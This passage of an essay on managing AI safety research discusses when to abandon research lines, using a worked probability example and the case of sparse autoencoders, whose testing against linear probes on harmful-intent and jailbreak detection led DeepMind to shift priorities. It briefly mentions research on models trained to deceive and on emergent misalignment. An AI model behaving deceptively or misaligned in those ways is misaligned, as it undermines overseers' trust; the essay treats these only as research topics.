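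Nanda and the researcher still disagree about what to do when a project is going badly. The researcher's success is a single case, and people who persisted for eight months and got nowhere are less likely to write about it. But Nanda mostly sees people with good mentors who can tell them whether a bad fortnight means the idea is wrong or they have a bug. Someone without that help could follow his default and abandon every project at its first real difficulty. A reasonable compromise is to ask, after a bad sprint, whether the team has learned why the idea failed. If it has, and the reason suggests something else to try, another sprint is easier to justify.

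### A worked example of stopping

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of new research lines are productive, that each project in a productive line has a 40% chance of a clear success, and that unproductive lines never have one. The probability that a productive line goes three projects without a success is 0.6³, or 0.216. If a new line has gone three projects without a success, the chance that it is productive is therefore (0.3 × 0.216) / (0.3 × 0.216 + 0.7), or about 8.5%.

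That calculation assumes good tests. The table also covers projects that are too small to reveal much, where even a productive line succeeds in only 15% of them. In the last column, productive lines succeed in 40% of their projects, but the tests are so lenient that unproductive lines appear to succeed in 20% of theirs.

| Projects without a success | Good tests | Small projects | Lenient tests |
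|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 21% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 18% | 12% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% | 9% |

Nine or ten failures in small projects cast as much doubt on a research line as three failures in good tests. A single success in a good test proves that the line is productive, but a success in a lenient test raises the chance that it is productive from 30% to only 46%.

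Whether to stop also depends on what else the team could do. After three failures with good tests, the next project on the line has a 3.4% chance of success, while the first project on a new line has a 12% chance. Even after one failure, the next project on the old line has only an 8% chance. If switching took no time or effort, and there was always another question as promising as the last one was at the start, the team should leave after a single failure.

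Switching takes time because a new line needs set-up. If set-up takes as long as one project, the quickest way to a clear success is to give each line up to two tries, which takes an average of 15 project-lengths. A limit of one try takes 16.7 and a limit of three takes 15.7, so stopping one try too early or too late adds little delay. A limit of five takes 18.8, and a team that never gives up on a line has a 70% chance of never succeeding. If set-up takes as long as two projects, the team should allow up to three tries.

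This explains much of the disagreement about persistence. A beginner in the second week of a small experiment loses little by starting another, so Nanda's default makes sense. A group that has spent half a year building tools should accept more failures before stopping, and more still if its next-best question is much less promising than the current one was at the start.

Acting on the calculation is much harder than doing it. Suppose a mentor has run the three failed projects and employs two engineers who know the line's code. The mentor can say that the experiments were too small, which would put the chance at 21% instead of 8.5%, and might be right. But the mentor also has reasons to want to believe this. If the line stops, the engineers might lose their jobs, and the mentor's talks and grant applications would look mistaken, whereas a fourth failure would mostly hurt the funder and the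 next trainees. Lock-in happens when people continue a line because they have committed staff, tools and reputations to it, although its prospects have worsened.

Existing tools justify some patience with a research line because they make the next project easier, but they aren't evidence that the underlying idea is true. The mentor could reduce the temptation to continue an unproductive line by writing down, before each project, what would count as a clear success and how likely the project is to find one if the line is productive. Someone with no stake in the line should then judge the result. It would also help if the engineers knew they would keep their jobs if the line ended.

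### The rise of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case of researchers leaving a line in AI safety is probably that of sparse autoencoders.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates the list as a sum of only a few of them. The reconstruction is *b* + *Dz*, where *D* is the dictionary, *z* contains the strengths of the chosen features and *b* is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between the original list and the reconstruction, with a penalty for using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

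Researchers hoped the features would be the model's own concepts. Training doesn't test for this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction from few entries, and nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare the features with.

Interest in sparse autoencoders took off in 2023, after Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors published one of the founding papers and Anthropic published another, *Towards Monosemanticity*. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale the method to larger models and study its basic science. That August, the team released Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

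Trainees took part from early on. One researcher remembers Cunningham working on the method at MATS in 2023. In summer 2024 Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied it as a fellow at PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. He found that features activate together in strongly uneven patterns rather than independently, which challenged a basic assumption about the method. Most of this work studied the autoencoders themselves. It could show that they had structure or flaws, but not whether they did anything that simpler tools couldn't.

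### Tests against simpler methods

The main simpler tool is a linear probe, which researchers train on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, to find a single direction in the model's activity that separates them. A sparse autoencoder finds its features without labels. If those features were the model's concepts, a classifier using only a few of them should not rely on coincidences in the training data, and should do better than a probe on unfamiliar examples.

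In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions, with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoders outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. An early write-up had been more favourable, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* the team calls its later results "substantially more negative". The MATS training programme also contributed to this work through Engels, a MATS fellow, who worked with Nanda and another researcher from DeepMind.

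The DeepMind team published its own results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, including requests with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous text contained.

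Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about twenty features it could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. In case the autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, the team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, apparently because the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for the task.

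It did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting. Some features responded to brackets at the end of a request. The team cleaned the data before running the comparison, which may have made the linear probes look better.

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and turn to other subjects, such as models deliberately trained to deceive. They said the harmful-intent result alone wouldn't have justified the change, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering them, and the few successes seemed contrived. They guessed that the field had over-invested in the method, though they didn't think it was useless. They also gave something close to a written condition for restarting, which is rarer than a condition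 for stopping. They said they might return to the method if an important and tractable direction emerged or if there was real progress on its core problems.

### Was this a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He pointed out that an autoencoder could split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, and a classifier using a few of them might still generalise no better than a linear probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on few concepts, rather than how well the autoencoder works. He also complained that researchers had chosen tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping, because a probe is hard to beat when you can label examples of exactly what you're looking for. He was more interested in cases where nobody can collect those examples, such as distinguishing a model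 that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the human believes.

Nanda replied that this was one of many results that had changed his mind. He argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for it. He would have been content with a small gap, but a large one suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept, or that the model did not have it.

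Another participant in the discussion put that last possibility more sharply, suggesting that the model might represent harm in a way that mostly, but not exactly, matches the human notion. An autoencoder that captured this representation would do worse than a probe on human labels, but researchers would learn more about the model from it. A better test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This is a good objection to using the harmful-intent result to decide whether the features are real. It is a weaker objection to the decision to change priorities, because a team that wants to catch harmful requests can use the probe.

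Marks also acknowledged that, although he had used autoencoder features to remove a gender cue from a classifier without any labels for gender, someone later did well on the same task by deleting gendered words. He agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should be much less hopeful.

An overlooked piece of trainee research came up in the same discussion. In 2023, a team at MATS had found that linear probes were excellent classifiers, and that subtracting the average activation for one class from the average for another gave a direction that worked well for both classifying and steering. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the team didn't compare the methods with sparse autoencoders, which were just arriving. A mentor who knew of both projects could have proposed that comparison to the next cohort, well over a year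 before DeepMind published its own comparison.

### Where the method stands in 2026

Research on sparse autoencoders has continued, and the results depend heavily on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed directly from the model's activity scored 84.5, while one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole difference. Classification studies that report an advantage for autoencoders have often compared them with weak alternatives, and some of the advantage disappears against stronger ones.

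The measures are also still in doubt. In one experiment with 128 known artificial features, a common kind of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 entries at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Other researchers found that in several settings, automatic interpretability scores for features were about as high for a network with random weights as for a trained one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) addresses the same concern, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can research the method on their own.

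Sparse autoencoders have done best where researchers didn't know what they were looking for. OpenAI used them to find the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment, and published the result three months after DeepMind announced its change of priorities. DeepMind didn't drop them entirely, and later released Gemma Scope 2. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn away from the method an overcorrection. Nanda still recommends it for exploring strange behaviour, and encourages substantially new versions. He wants newcomers to avoid what he calls the tail end of a fad, in which people make small improvements to the method or apply it to some task just to see what happens.

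### Lock-in or self-correction?

The DeepMind team mostly corrected itself. It had made sparse autoencoders its main subject and built a large public resource for them, and then it designed a test that the autoencoders could fail. When they failed, the team published the result and turned to other work, less than a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

However, Google DeepMind's researchers later wrote that they had been slow, having made significant tactical errors and learned little in the first six months about whether the method could deliver what they wanted. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activity from a given number of entries. That score kept improving, but nobody knew how good it had to be before the method was useful. In terms of the worked example, this was a lenient test, because an unpromising research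 line could pass it. They learned more from one task in which the method had to beat a strong alternative. They might have run such a test in early 2024 if they had set a stopping condition at the start, such as reconsidering the line if classifiers built on a few features could not match linear probes within six months.

It is harder to say whether the rest of the field is locked in. The large number of papers is weak evidence of lock-in, since the method still has uses and many of the papers look for its limits. Lock-in would better explain the papers Nanda complains about, where a group has a working set-up and looks for something to do with it. A salaried team at a large company can also change subject more easily than most. DeepMind's researchers kept their jobs and could use much of their expertise elsewhere, whereas a trainee with one paper on sparse autoencoders, or a start-up founded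 to sell them, would lose far more by switching.

Improving a tool and using it are separate decisions. DeepMind largely stopped trying to improve autoencoders but kept the option of using them. A programme could likewise refuse further projects that aim only for a slightly better autoencoder, while letting any trainee use one where it suits the question.

### Programmes that combine both forms

PIBBSS runs a three-month summer fellowship and, since January 2024, an affiliate programme for sustained research. In 2024 its twelve fellows worked on very different subjects, including consciousness in language models, cultural evolution and the mathematics of causality. According to PIBBSS, six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. A summer fellowship is a quick way to try an unusual idea, even if most such ideas fail, and the affiliate programme lets PIBBSS support the few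 that deserve more time. But its review of that summer doesn't report how many fellows became affiliates, and it lists better support after the fellowship as something to improve.

The MATS extension is a similar arrangement for people who have already started a project. In spring 2024 it lasted four months, and MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. It based its decisions on mentors' endorsements, outside funding and a research plan assessed by alumni and contractors. Almost all of the fellows wanted to continue because they had only just gained momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from a publishable result.

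About 75% of MATS extension fellows went on to publish a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also reports that 57% published a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole cohort, so the proportion of all extension fellows is either about 43% or 57%. The estimate comes from 18 people who answered a survey or gave an interview about five months later. MATS had also picked fellows with promising plans, so the figures don't measure how much the extra time added. It doesn't seem to have published comparable figures for the longer extensions it now offers.

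Extra time did not guarantee a handover. Some fellows in 2024 were extending an earlier fellow's research, but they didn't know that person and nobody introduced them at the start. MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved them several weeks. It expects research managers to introduce their own fellows to each other but thinks this is difficult across a whole cohort. A searchable list of past projects, with a contact for each, would meet much of this need.

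The MATS extension is also a natural point to stop a research line. Now that about three-quarters of fellows go on to it, it could become automatic. Reviewers could decide separately whether to support the fellow for another six to twelve months and whether the research question merits that time. If they want to keep the fellow but drop the question, MATS could fund a new project and ask for a short note on why the old one ended.

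### Lines that end for other reasons

Research lines often end for reasons that have little to do with the disappointing evidence that stopping conditions address. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it in May 2024 after its two leaders left. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the oldest research centres on risks from AI, closed in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had pioneered agent foundations, moved from technical research to communications and policy the same year. These events don't show that the questions were exhausted, and Dovetail's fellows and ILIAD attendees still work on some of them.

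A research line can also end because it succeeded. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, partly for safety reasons. The technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard way to train commercial chatbots, and most of the people who now improve it don't consider themselves safety researchers. When other engineers take over a technique like this, somebody in AI safety should probably keep a small project going on how it fails, since those engineers have other priorities.

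Mentors can't plan for all of these endings, but they can make them less disruptive by keeping the handover notes somewhere that will outlast the host organisation.
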